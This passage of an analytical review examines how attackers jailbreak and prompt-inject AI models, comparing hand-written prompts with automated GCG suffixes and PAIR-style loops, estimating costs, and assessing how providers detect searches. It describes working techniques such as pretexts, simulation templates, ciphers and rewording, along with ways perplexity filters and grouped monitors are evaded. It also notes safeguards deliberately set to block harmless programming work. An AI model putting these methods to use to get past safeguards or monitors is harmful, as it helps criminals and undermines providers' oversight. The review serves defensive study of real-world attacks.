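The share of individual attempts that came from programs must be higher than 5%, although the paper also applies the 5.2% figure to attacks. Manual sessions averaged eight attempts, which adds up to about 152,000 and leaves up to 63,000, or 29% of the total, for programs. (The paper's average of 472.5 attempts per automated session can't be right for all 868 of these sessions, since they would then contain more attempts than the whole dataset.)

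### Why the people who automated did better

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), for example, uses the gap of 22 percentage points to argue for automating more of this work. But the gap doesn't measure how much a given person would gain by switching to a program. Someone who typed three prompts and lost interest counts as a manual failure, and over 40% of Crucible's users never solved a challenge. Those who wrote a program knew how to code and had probably decided to keep going.

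The mix of challenges doesn't seem to explain the gap. Mulla and colleagues point out that people rarely write a program for something they can solve in a few minutes, so automation is more common on hard challenges. But if the users who automated had succeeded at the manual rate for each challenge they tried, they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly the overall manual rate. The automated success rate was also higher on 25 of the 30 challenges, though often with only a handful of automated users.

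The clearest case for automation is a challenge called "popcorn", in which a chatbot guards a table in a database. About 22 of the 26 users automated, and half of them succeeded. None of the users who didn't automate succeeded. One program made 614 attempts before it got the secret. The prompt that worked was a short, readable request with a slightly misspelled table name and an assurance that the query was permitted. This pretext was much like the ones attackers type by hand, but few people would have continued through 613 failed attempts to find it.

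Sending more prompts didn't always help. In the hardest challenge, "brig1", users had to get an AI agent to run commands on a computer and reveal protected information. In total, 311 people made 55,201 attempts, and 14 of them succeeded. The success rate was 6% with automation and 4% without, but the 6% comes from a single success.

When manual work succeeded, it took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated work. In one challenge, a user got the secret on the twelfth try by presenting it as the answer to a riddle. The comparison of times is also skewed, because most people who solved the easiest challenges didn't need a program.

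### One search program against a crowd

Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to 12 published defences and compared people and programs on the same targets. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and had the expertise and computing power to use any method they liked. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for many of them were close to zero.

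They used GCG against only one defence, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. Despite this result, they consider gradient-based attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. They say the number of possible prompts is vast, and a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Their choice of methods is useful evidence because they could easily have run GCG more often.

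The researchers used a genetic search against eight of the 12 defences. A language model read some of the earlier attempts with their scores and wrote new attempts, another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the program kept the most promising. It could query each target up to 800 times. People attacked the same eight defences in an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They typed their attacks into a text box and watched what the AI agent did.

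Nasr and colleagues then compared results on 29 scenarios, each pairing a defence with a model, that both the program and the contestants had attempted. The program succeeded in 20 of them (69%), while at least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29.

Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. So the crowd's perfect record owed more to its size and variety than to any one person's skill.

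The researchers warn that such comparisons are difficult. Hundreds of people could try a scenario, while the program had only one run at it. Its results varied so much that several runs would probably have done better. Contestants ranged from experts to beginners and put more effort into some scenarios than others. Comparing people and the program by number of attempts doesn't solve the problem, because a person takes much longer over each attempt. Giving the program more queries might not have helped much, since its success rate usually levelled off after 100 to 200.

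### Two contests in indirect prompt injection

In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 839 people tried to write an email that would make an AI assistant send a message without its user's permission. The contest was well suited to automation because the goal was easy to check, contestants learned which parts of an attack had worked, and there was no penalty for failure. The organisers added random characters to the name of the assistant's email tool to stop contestants finding it by brute force.

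The contestants made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 different prompts, which Abdelnabi and colleagues describe as human-written. Contestants averaged 550 submissions each, so some may have used scripts, at least to send their emails. The leading teams used methods a person could easily think of, such as imitating the markers that open a new user message, switching languages, or adding an invented conversation about the email.

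After the contest, the organisers had a language model sort successful attacks into 12 techniques and used the list to generate 500 new prompts. Of these, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against the stronger GPT-5.2. This method could produce new attacks quickly, but it relied on techniques people had already discovered.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants entered their attacks through a web page and made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The web page made it harder to run a program that searches for attacks automatically, but participants could still have pasted in attacks written by a chatbot.

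The most successful strategies used readable text. Participants planted fake reasoning for the model to continue, told it to stop thinking critically, or promised rewards and threatened punishments. One participant wrote a template that presented the situation as a simulation. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

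### Jailbreaks from bounty hunters and professionals

People who look for jailbreaks in return for a bounty have a strong reason to choose whatever works. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, put together 28 jailbreaks to test how much each one reduces a model's performance. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards:

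| Source | Jailbreaks | Found by an optimization program |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bug bounty programme | 15 | 0 |
| Professional red-teaming organisations | 5 | 0 |
| Academic papers on jailbreaks | 6 | 1 (GCG) |
| Pliny, a well-known online jailbreaker | 1 | 0 |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 1 | 1 |

Nineteen of the 28 use ciphers, which turn a request into symbols such as emoji, runes or chess moves. The encoded requests would look like gibberish in a log, although people designed the codes.

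This collection doesn't show how common each method is, because Zhu and colleagues selected the jailbreaks to cover a range of techniques. They also included only those that need no language model to construct, which excludes attacks such as PAIR. It's also unclear from the descriptions whether a bounty hunter used a program to help come up with a cipher.

The strongest attack in the collection was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, one of the two optimized attacks. It is an automated black-box method that searches for a string to put in front of a request to get it past a safety classifier, a separate model that blocks dangerous exchanges. A single run against Anthropic's classifiers produced 135 such strings. In tests with 25 harmful biology requests, 92% to 100% got through, and the attack reduced the models' performance on harmless biology questions by less than 5%.

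Its closest competitor was a readable story about a government biosecurity drill, from a professional red-teaming organisation. With this story, 84% of the requests got through on two of the three models, but performance fell by 10% to 14%. The GCG strings hardly affected performance, but they can't have got past the classifier very often, because Zhu and colleagues found that only the leading jailbreak did so at a high rate with little loss of performance. They took the GCG strings from an existing dataset, so the result doesn't show what a new GCG search could achieve.

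### Where a program has the advantage

A program benefits most when it can tell whether an attack worked and try again. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured this by having three leading models attack each other in 21 scenarios, with up to 15 attempts each time. Depending on the defending model, the success rate rose from 0–1% on the first attempt to 7.9–16.8% after 15 attempts, and it was still rising.

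The attacking model also needed to see its earlier attempts and the replies. In a smaller test, it succeeded in 13 of 36 trials with that history and in none of 36 without it, even though it still had 15 attempts. The defending model normally saw each attempt without the earlier ones. In another test, letting it see them too reduced the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%.

These results help reconcile the Crucible study with the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran. In Crucible, a program can detect exactly when it has succeeded because it receives a flag, and failed attempts have almost no downside. A user with a script can therefore keep trying for longer than a similar user who types each prompt. In the competition, one run of a program competed against hundreds of people with different ideas, and the crowd needed only one good idea to win a scenario.

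Programs can gain from variety too. Jain and colleagues' three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful attacks as the best model found alone, though they also used three times as many trials. The team also organised a contest in March and April 2026, but contestants had to submit attacking programs, so it can't show whether people would have chosen to automate. The 21 entries and the organisers' own program succeeded in 19.6% of the scored trials against a small open-weight model. Automating an attack didn't guarantee that it worked well, since success rates differed by 23 percentage points between attacking programs.

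People still have one advantage over automated tools, however many attempts the tools make, because an attacking model may refuse to write certain attacks. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore regard human testing as a necessary complement. Professional testers also combine the two because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* recommends automation partly to estimate how often a failure will occur.

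Many criminal requests don't produce anything like a flag, a secret string that a program can check for. A program can't easily check whether a phishing email would fool someone or whether instructions are correct, so it has to rely on a judge model. The judge model that Chao and colleagues chose for PAIR missed almost half of the real jailbreaks.

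## Why would an attacker prefer a readable prompt?

Attackers write readable prompts mainly because a false story or a change of wording is often enough to get past a refusal. Optimized suffixes take much more work and rarely succeed on the leading closed models, and uncensored models let attackers avoid refusals altogether. Other common explanations, such as filters for gibberish and the risk of a ban, have less evidence. These reasons explain the lack of suffixes better than the lack of loops in which an attacker model refines the prompts, since those loops are cheap and work directly on closed models.

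### Simple attacks on earlier systems

Researchers noticed a similar gap between theory and practice before chatbots became popular. Thousands of papers had described ways to fool spam filters, malware scanners and image classifiers, often by using gradients to find small changes to an input that make a model misjudge it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers fool these systems in simpler ways. They examined three cases in detail and searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The search returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

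One example is Facebook's defence against spam, which has four layers, whereas research papers usually assume a single classifier that either blocks or allows a post. The first three layers check for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and suspicious behaviour, and only the last evaluates the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, so they get little feedback to guide a search for a post that would get through. The layer that detects automation also blocks programs that send many queries in a short time.

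In another case, a security company shared data from its phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to recognise fake login pages. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers reviewed about half of them and found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool it. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Anyone with an image editor can make these changes, and phishers have used similar tricks for decades.

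Apruzzese and colleagues thought these pages were unlikely to come from gradient computations, but admitted that only the attackers could confirm it. The sample would also exclude any optimized page that made the detector confident it was harmless, because such a page would never have reached the analysts.

The remaining case was a 2021 competition to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Contestants could submit as often as they liked, but if they tied on successes, the one who had used fewer queries ranked higher. Four teams got every page past every detector.

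| Place | Queries | What is known about the team |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two experts, who finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Method not published |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably used a program |

The winners had planned to build a copy of the detectors and attack that, but this would have taken too many queries to win, so they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. The fourth team used about 31 times as many queries, but probably needed little human effort. The number of queries is a poor measure of the resources an attack takes because it leaves out people's time and expertise, so the competition doesn't show that manual attacks take fewer resources overall.

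Researchers had paid little attention to such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% included experiments on real systems, and 27% didn't mention economics. In a 2023 talk, they added that just three papers gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort. When they returned to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients, they answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Later papers still rely on their work, including *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which cites it when noting the lack of concrete evidence that attackers use gradients to evade network intrusion detection systems.

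Attackers often can't get the access that researchers assume. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry. Only 4.1% gave outsiders enough access for a white-box attack on a finished model, while 34.6% gave enough for a black-box attack. Companies also tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. Of the 11 published black-box attacks the paper compared, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of respondents reported.

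These results only partly apply to chatbots. Anyone can open an account with a commercial chatbot and send it hundreds of prompts, so query limits are less of a barrier. But white-box access to closed models is just as scarce.

Microsoft's testers came to a similar view of newer systems. One lesson Bullwinkel, Kumar and colleagues (2025) drew from testing more than 100 generative AI products was "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". They found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones. This is useful evidence because they had the skills and computing power to use either. However, they were looking for any weakness in a product, whereas a criminal usually needs one particular answer.

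### A case where ordinary people use gradients

Some people with no training in machine learning do use gradient-based attacks. Artists have downloaded Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago, millions of times. It slightly changes a picture's pixels so that an image generator trained on the picture learns the wrong style. Glaze uses gradients to find these changes, but the artist only has to choose a picture and start the program.

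Glaze shows that difficult mathematics doesn't prevent wide use if someone hides it behind a simple interface, though artists use it to defend their work rather than to commit crimes. Artists also need a tool, because nobody can work out by hand which tiny changes to thousands of pixels will mislead a model. Someone who wants a chatbot to write a phishing email can reword the request by hand instead.

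### When rewording is enough

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards with a small change of wording. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who had read the White House's report on the jailbreak, described it to The Atlantic (quoted in Willison, 2026). The testers gave Fable 5 deliberately insecure code. It refused to "review the code for security issues" but agreed to "fix this code". The testers then carried out further steps by hand. Moussouris did not consider this a failure, since helping people repair their code is part of what the model is for.

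Anthropic also played down the danger. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's safeguards to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, and it says the rewording got through only this safety margin. It has since trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more legitimate programming work.

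The Fable case therefore shows how easily a person can get a borderline request past a refusal, but it doesn't show that rewording works for every request. Before release, Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for a wide range of forbidden requests.

Many attackers only need help with borderline requests. Scanning a website, fixing a script and designing a login page are ordinary tasks that become harmful because of who the target is. A model can't check who owns the target, which is why the false claims of permission in the Talos logs worked so often. A search program would be more useful for requests that are dangerous whatever the reason, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. The best-performing automated attack in the collection by Zhu and colleagues was aimed at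 safeguards against such requests.

### Do suffixes work on closed models?

The lack of gradients on closed models makes optimizing a suffix harder but not impossible. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could search by random changes instead, much like the EPFL program. This works best when the target returns a score for each attempt. A chatbot that gives the same refusal every time provides much less guidance, so an attacker may prefer to make the suffix on an open-weight model and hope it also works on the chatbot.

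Besides their success against GPT-3.5, Zou and colleagues reported success rates of 53.6% against GPT-4 and 66% against Google's PaLM-2. But *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that optimized strings transferred inconsistently between 13 open models. Models whose safety training used comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with strings optimized directly on them. Models trained only to imitate good answers were much more vulnerable, although they refused plain harmful requests.

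More recent results are worse for attackers targeting leading closed models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimized suffixes on the small open model Qwen3-4B and tested them on seven other models. The suffixes were meant to make an AI agent follow planted instructions, not to get a forbidden answer. The difference between the lower and higher figures below mostly reflects whether a suffix was optimized for one task or for many.

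| Target | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4–29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7–22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9–7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% |

Even these rates overstate the method's success, because they exclude cases in which the search had already failed on Qwen3-4B. The suffixes worked fairly well on much larger models from the same family but rarely on other companies' models. An attacker targeting a new version of an open model might therefore do well by optimizing suffixes on an older model from the same family, but Claude and GPT have no open-weight relatives as close.

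Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, improved transfer by trying each optimized string both before and after the request and counting a success if either position worked. With this one extra attempt, the success rate on Vicuna of suffixes made on Llama 2 rose from 24% to 73%. But all five models in the study were small and open, and the gains were mostly on models that were already easy to attack. When the target was Llama 2 or Qwen2.5, strings made on another model never worked more than 5% of the time.

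Ben-Tov and colleagues made suffixes that worked on up to five times as many new requests, without using more computing power. This would help someone who wants to reuse one suffix for many purposes. It doesn't solve the problem of reaching a closed model, because the suffixes transferred better to new requests, not to other models.

A suffix can also stop working when the developer retrains the model. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) studied this with a deliberately simple rule that the model must never write the word "purple". They trained three models on examples that included ten GCG suffixes, then found that ten new suffixes made for the models' previous versions all failed on the retrained models.

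Kim and colleagues then ran GCG again on the retrained models and found suffixes that worked. Two of the models followed the rule 8.7% and 0% of the time. For one model, however, the search took 2,300 steps instead of 500, and the suffix grew from 100 tokens to 300. This is a problem for developers of open-weight models, because an attacker can always run the search again. With a closed model, the attacker can't optimize against the new version and has to rely on transfer again.

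### Filters that catch gibberish

A developer can detect many optimized suffixes by measuring perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

where each *p* is the probability the model gives to a token after reading the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If it gives every token a probability of 1 in 5,000, the perplexity is 5,000. Ordinary sentences score low and a typical GCG suffix scores very high, so a filter can block any prompt above a chosen threshold. Kim and colleagues mention a version by Alon and Kamfonas that also takes the length of the prompt into account.

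Another defence is to have a second model paraphrase the prompt before the main model sees it. A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a readable request but breaks a string that depends on exact tokens. In the "purple" experiment, paraphrasing stopped nearly all of the GCG attacks.

Both defences are much weaker against an attacker who plans for them. Kim and colleagues broke all three input defences they tested once they took the defence into account. Ben-Tov and colleagues instead defended against the attack by weakening the suffix's influence inside the model, which at least halved the attack success rate with little effect on ordinary use.

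Filters may therefore stop people who paste in published strings, but they can't be the reason attackers don't use automated methods that produce readable text, such as PAIR and AutoDAN. Some attackers also don't mind prompts that look strange, since bounty hunters used ciphers. An advantage of a cipher is that its inventor understands it and can change it.

### Repairing and sharing a prompt

When a readable prompt fails, the user can guess which part triggered the refusal and change it. Shen and colleagues nearly doubled the success rate of popular jailbreaks by rewriting a tenth of the words. A failed suffix gives no such clues, so the user usually has to run another search.

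People can also learn a method from a readable prompt. A reader of Trim's forum tutorial could apply its techniques to a different request, but would learn nothing from a row of word fragments. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that handmade jailbreaks circulate more widely online than optimized suffixes. People are more likely to pass on something they can understand and adapt, even though a 20-token string is easier to paste than a page of role-play.

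Readable prompts also have an advantage in long tasks. GCG is designed to make one reply begin with agreement, but some of the attackers in the Talos logs kept an AI assistant working for thousands of steps. If an attacker claims that the work is part of a hacking contest, the claim stays in the conversation and gives the assistant a reason to continue each time it reconsiders. A suffix gives no reason and might have to work again whenever the attacker asks for something new. This is an inference from how GCG works, but it is consistent with how attackers store pretexts in an assistant's memory.

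### Changing the model instead

An attacker who is tired of refusals can switch to an uncensored model. *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, a June 2026 report by the security company ReliaQuest, describes a growing preference for such models. Forum users recommend open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral because they are predictable and private, and no provider can cut off a session. One Russian-speaking user complained that GPT models are censored more heavily with each update and have been "unusable for a long time now". Some forums have whole threads that rank uncensored models.

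The logs Cisco Talos studied seem to contradict this, because the attackers in them relied heavily on commercial assistants such as Claude Code and Codex. But Talos looked at computers that ran those assistants, so its sample can't show what share of criminals use something else. ReliaQuest's evidence has the opposite bias, because people satisfied with a commercial model have less reason to complain about it on a forum. ReliaQuest also gives no count of the posts on either side.

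Other security companies describe a mixed market. ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face that their makers advertise as free of guardrails, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days, but it also found that criminals increasingly rent access to leading commercial models. Flashpoint reports that attackers are systematically building their own malicious models, but Rapid7 found that most criminal AI services depend on jailbreaks, commercial services or adapted open-weight models rather than original models. Some of this disagreement may be about terminology, since a seller could describe a lightly altered open-weight model as custom-made.

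The simplest explanation for these differing reports is that criminals use both kinds of model. Closed models give better answers, but uncensored models more reliably answer requests that closed ones refuse. ReliaQuest itself found that jailbreaks for Claude, Grok and ChatGPT still circulate, and that some buyers want the best models without the usual restrictions. One seller offered accounts from programmes that give verified security professionals more freedom, first for $140 and later for up to $600. ReliaQuest could not confirm that the accounts were real.

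With this choice of models, attackers have little use for GCG. The program needs a model's parameters, but someone who has the parameters can use software such as Heretic to remove most refusals permanently. Attackers can't do that to a closed model, but they can't run GCG on it directly either. Attacker-model loops don't need the parameters, so they can run against closed models.

### The risk of a ban

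Automated attempts might attract a provider's attention and get the attacker's account banned. ReliaQuest lists a lower risk of being banned among the reasons criminals want verified accounts, but it doesn't say whether programs get banned more often than people who type their own prompts. Someone who argues with a chatbot for an hour also leaves a record of refused requests.

The risk also depends on the method, because a provider sees PAIR's failed attempts but not those of a GCG search run on the attacker's own hardware. PAIR could therefore be a poor choice for someone with a single verified account worth hundreds of dollars, but the risk matters less to someone who can buy stolen or resold API keys for a few dollars each. The lab that tested more than 12,000 ways of extracting Claude's reasoning evidently accepted the risk.

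### What one success might cost

A rough calculation can show which of these obstacles matters most. The expected cost of one success is

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{setup cost} + \text{tries} \times \text{cost per try}}{\text{chance of success}}$$

The chance of success is the chance that at least one try in the whole set works, and the formula assumes that an attacker who fails starts a new set at the same price.

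*On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) ran GCG on two A100s, which are data-centre graphics processors. One suffix took about 12 hours, or 24 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, the server rental price Trim quoted in 2026, the computing costs $72. If the attacker's time is worth $30 an hour, and running the search and checking the result takes one hour of it, the setup costs $102. Ten tries at one minute each add $5, and the fee for sending the prompts is negligible.

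Suppose an attacker writing a prompt by hand spends ten minutes on the first version ($5) and two minutes on each of ten tries ($10 in total). The success rates for suffixes in the table are rounded from the transfer tests on Qwen3-4B, and the 15% for hand-written prompts is the rate for role-play in the student contest.

| Approach | Setup | Ten tries | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
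| Suffix against GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $102 | $5 | 2% | $5,350 |
| The same, with free computing | $30 | $5 | 2% | $1,750 |
| Suffix against a larger Qwen model | $102 | $5 | 30% | $357 |
| Hand-written prompt, if it is just as unreliable | $5 | $10 | 2% | $750 |
| Hand-written prompt at the contest's rate | $5 | $10 | 15% | $100 |

Unreliability has the largest effect on a suffix's cost. Free computing would reduce the cost by about two thirds, but raising the chance of success from 2% to 30% would reduce it by 93%. Even 2% is too high for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose measured rates were lower. The contest's 15% comes from a small model and is probably too high for the leading ones, but a hand-written prompt that worked only 0.3% of the time would still be cheaper than the $5,350 suffix.

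Computing is the larger part of the setup cost in this example, but the attacker's time can cost more. Liao and Sun's standard GCG searches took about 1.2 hours per request, which would cost less than $4 on one rented GPU, compared with $30 for the attacker's hour of work. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at Sophos, made a similar point about older attacks in a 2022 discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues. He said the optimization "is not the expensive part" and that the real expense is building a tool that can produce varied attacks without obvious signs of their origin.

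Reuse could make a suffix affordable. If a string that cost $5,350 worked on 1,000 victims, it would cost about $5 per victim. But an attacker can reuse a readable prompt too, so to justify its cost, the suffix would also have to work more often than the best readable prompt or keep working for longer.

The same calculation gives a very different result for attacker-model loops. If the software is already installed and each attempt costs 10 cents for both models combined, 15 attempts cost $1.50. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, leading models succeeded in 7.9% to 16.8% of cases within 15 attempts, or about $9 to $19 per success. That figure excludes the time needed to install the program and check its results, but it is still far below the estimate for hand-written prompts. An attacker who keeps meeting refusals could therefore save money with a loop, though there is no reason to set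 one up if the second or third wording works.

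## Could automated attacks be in use without being seen?

Attackers could be using automated jailbreaks that no one has reported. Unreported use is much more likely for attacker-model loops, whose prompts can look like a person wrote them, than for gibberish suffixes.

### Why the record could understate use

Investigators mostly see the files of people who slipped up. Cisco Talos had prompt logs to study because "actors make mistakes and chatbots leave artifacts". Someone who can set up a search program may also be better at keeping files off an exposed server. The logs Talos found also have gaps. A Turkish-speaking operator ran as many as 582 cryptocurrency miners, mostly on other people's machines, but the recovered conversations don't show whether AI helped build the mining tools.

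Skilled attackers do sometimes appear in public reports, though. Talos describes some of the operators it reports on as advanced, and Anthropic caught a group that public reporting links to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. The group's AI agents rebuilt its malware each time a security product detected it, until none did. An automated jailbreak uses the same cycle of trying, checking and revising, so at least this group could probably build one if it saw a need.

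Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic prefers notable and novel cases, which should favour unusual jailbreaks, but a developer has a reason to leave out a technique that still works, because describing it could help other attackers. Researchers are cautious for the same reason. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) published their results but not their attack strings.

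No provider can see an attack on a model that runs on the attacker's own computer, but an attacker who has the model can remove its refusals instead of attacking it with prompts.

A provider can also detect an attack but blame the wrong person. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to target European political parties and media, accessing it with stolen API keys for a month. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its traffic blended in with the key owners' traffic. If someone sent prompts from garak this way, the prompts would look like the key owner's own testing.

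### What each observer can see

Copying a published attack, running a published tool and adapting a method leave different traces, and no one is well placed to detect all three.

| Observer | Copying | Running | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Yes, by searching for the published text | Sometimes, if the program queries the provider's service | Sometimes, from the same pattern of queries |
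| Security firm with recovered files | Yes, if the log survives | Yes, from the program, its settings and its output | Yes, by comparing the code with the published version |
| Forum monitor | If a member posts the text | If members discuss, share or sell the tool | Only if someone describes the changes |
| Web scanner | Yes, by searching for the published text | Only if the planted text looks machine-made | Only if the planted text looks machine-made |

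A security firm can best identify an attacker's method when it has the attacker's files. A folder of scored attempts next to a copy of PAIR would show that a search took place, and changes to the code would show how the attacker adapted it. But firms rarely recover files this complete, and finding a program doesn't prove that anyone ran it, as with the "godmode" skill in Unit 42's case.

A provider has far more cases but sees only what reaches its service, so it misses a GCG search that runs on the attacker's hardware. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds suspicious activity through detection tools, an enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. Its investigators then review what the user did, so they may notice strange text that the tools missed.

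Monitoring forums shows what people say about tools, which may have little to do with what they use. Web scans can find planted text, but they don't show how its author produced it. It is usually impossible to tell from a gibberish string whether the author ran a standard tool or modified it, and readable text may give no sign that a program was involved.

### How a provider could recognise a search

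An automated search usually sends many similar requests, many of which fail. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, note that their attack "incurs many flags during optimisation" and suggest that providers monitor requests in batches as well as individually.

Sabolić and colleagues tested this idea with a system that groups each new request with similar earlier ones from all users. When a group reaches five requests, a language model reads a sample and decides whether they add up to an attack. If so, the system blocks every later request in that group. The researchers attacked this system and an ordinary filter with 35 harmful requests, and counted a success when a request got through.

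| Measure | Filter that judges each request alone | Filter with grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Success of Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% |
| Success of PAIR | 80% | 9% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

Grouping stopped most of the unmodified attacks, but it blocked ten times as many harmless requests. Out of a million harmless requests, it would block about 35,000. An investigator using the same system to look for past attacks would have to sort through a similar number of false alarms. The researchers also found that attackers can adapt to this kind of defence.

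Most of the defences that companies use today judge each request or conversation separately, according to Sabolić and colleagues. Anthropic has software that groups and summarises conversations, and has used it to investigate misuse. But it hasn't published figures on how often this software would detect a program such as PAIR, so such a program could have been run against a commercial model without anyone recognising it.

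*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduced the grouping method to catch hackers who split a task between accounts. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly stopped 2% to 3% of the harmless conversations. With 100 for every harmful one, it caught 66% of the attacks and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the harmless conversations, while a standard monitor with the same rate of false alarms caught 55% of the attacks. Grouping has less of an advantage when the amount of harmless traffic is very large, as it is for a big provider.

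The method also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which Brown and colleagues had not expected. Six testers spent two months attacking the monitor and made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs. They tended to reuse variations of the same jailbreak after switching IDs, so the monitor could connect attempts that looked unrelated.

Providers can also link accounts by other signs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic traced the companies through IP addresses and details attached to the requests. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

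These campaigns were much larger than most searches for a jailbreak. The smallest involved over 150,000 exchanges, while a full PAIR attack on one request takes at most 90 queries. Anthropic's detection of the campaigns shows that it can recognise bulk automation, but not that it would notice someone who runs PAIR a few times.

### Improbable text and polite conversations

Perplexity filters, which flag text to which a language model assigns low probability, are very good at catching standard GCG suffixes. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), they caught every GCG prompt and flagged none of the same requests without suffixes. False alarms are a bigger problem on a real service, because code, web addresses and mathematics can also have high perplexity, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out.

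The filters are far less useful against optimized text that reads smoothly. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a median perplexity of 29,885 for GCG suffixes and 23 for its own. *AutoDAN: Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), which describes a different program from Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN, reports a perplexity of 12 for its suffixes, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary users' prompts. A filter would have had to block over 90% of normal prompts to reduce this program's success rate below 60%.

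Monitors can also miss readable attacks in which each message looks polite. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that scores a conversation after every turn and raises an alarm if the signs of harm build up. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor caught only 12% of these, and it raised false alarms in 15% of the clean conversations. This was one design, and others may do better.

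### The arithmetic of absence

If investigators examine many cases and never see a method, it probably isn't very common, and statistics can put a rough upper limit on its frequency. Surgeons face the same problem when an operation has had no complications so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend estimating the upper 95% limit on the risk as about 3/*n* after *n* patients without a complication.

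The rule follows from the chance of seeing nothing. If a share *p* of attackers use a method, and investigators would always notice it, the chance of finding no users in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

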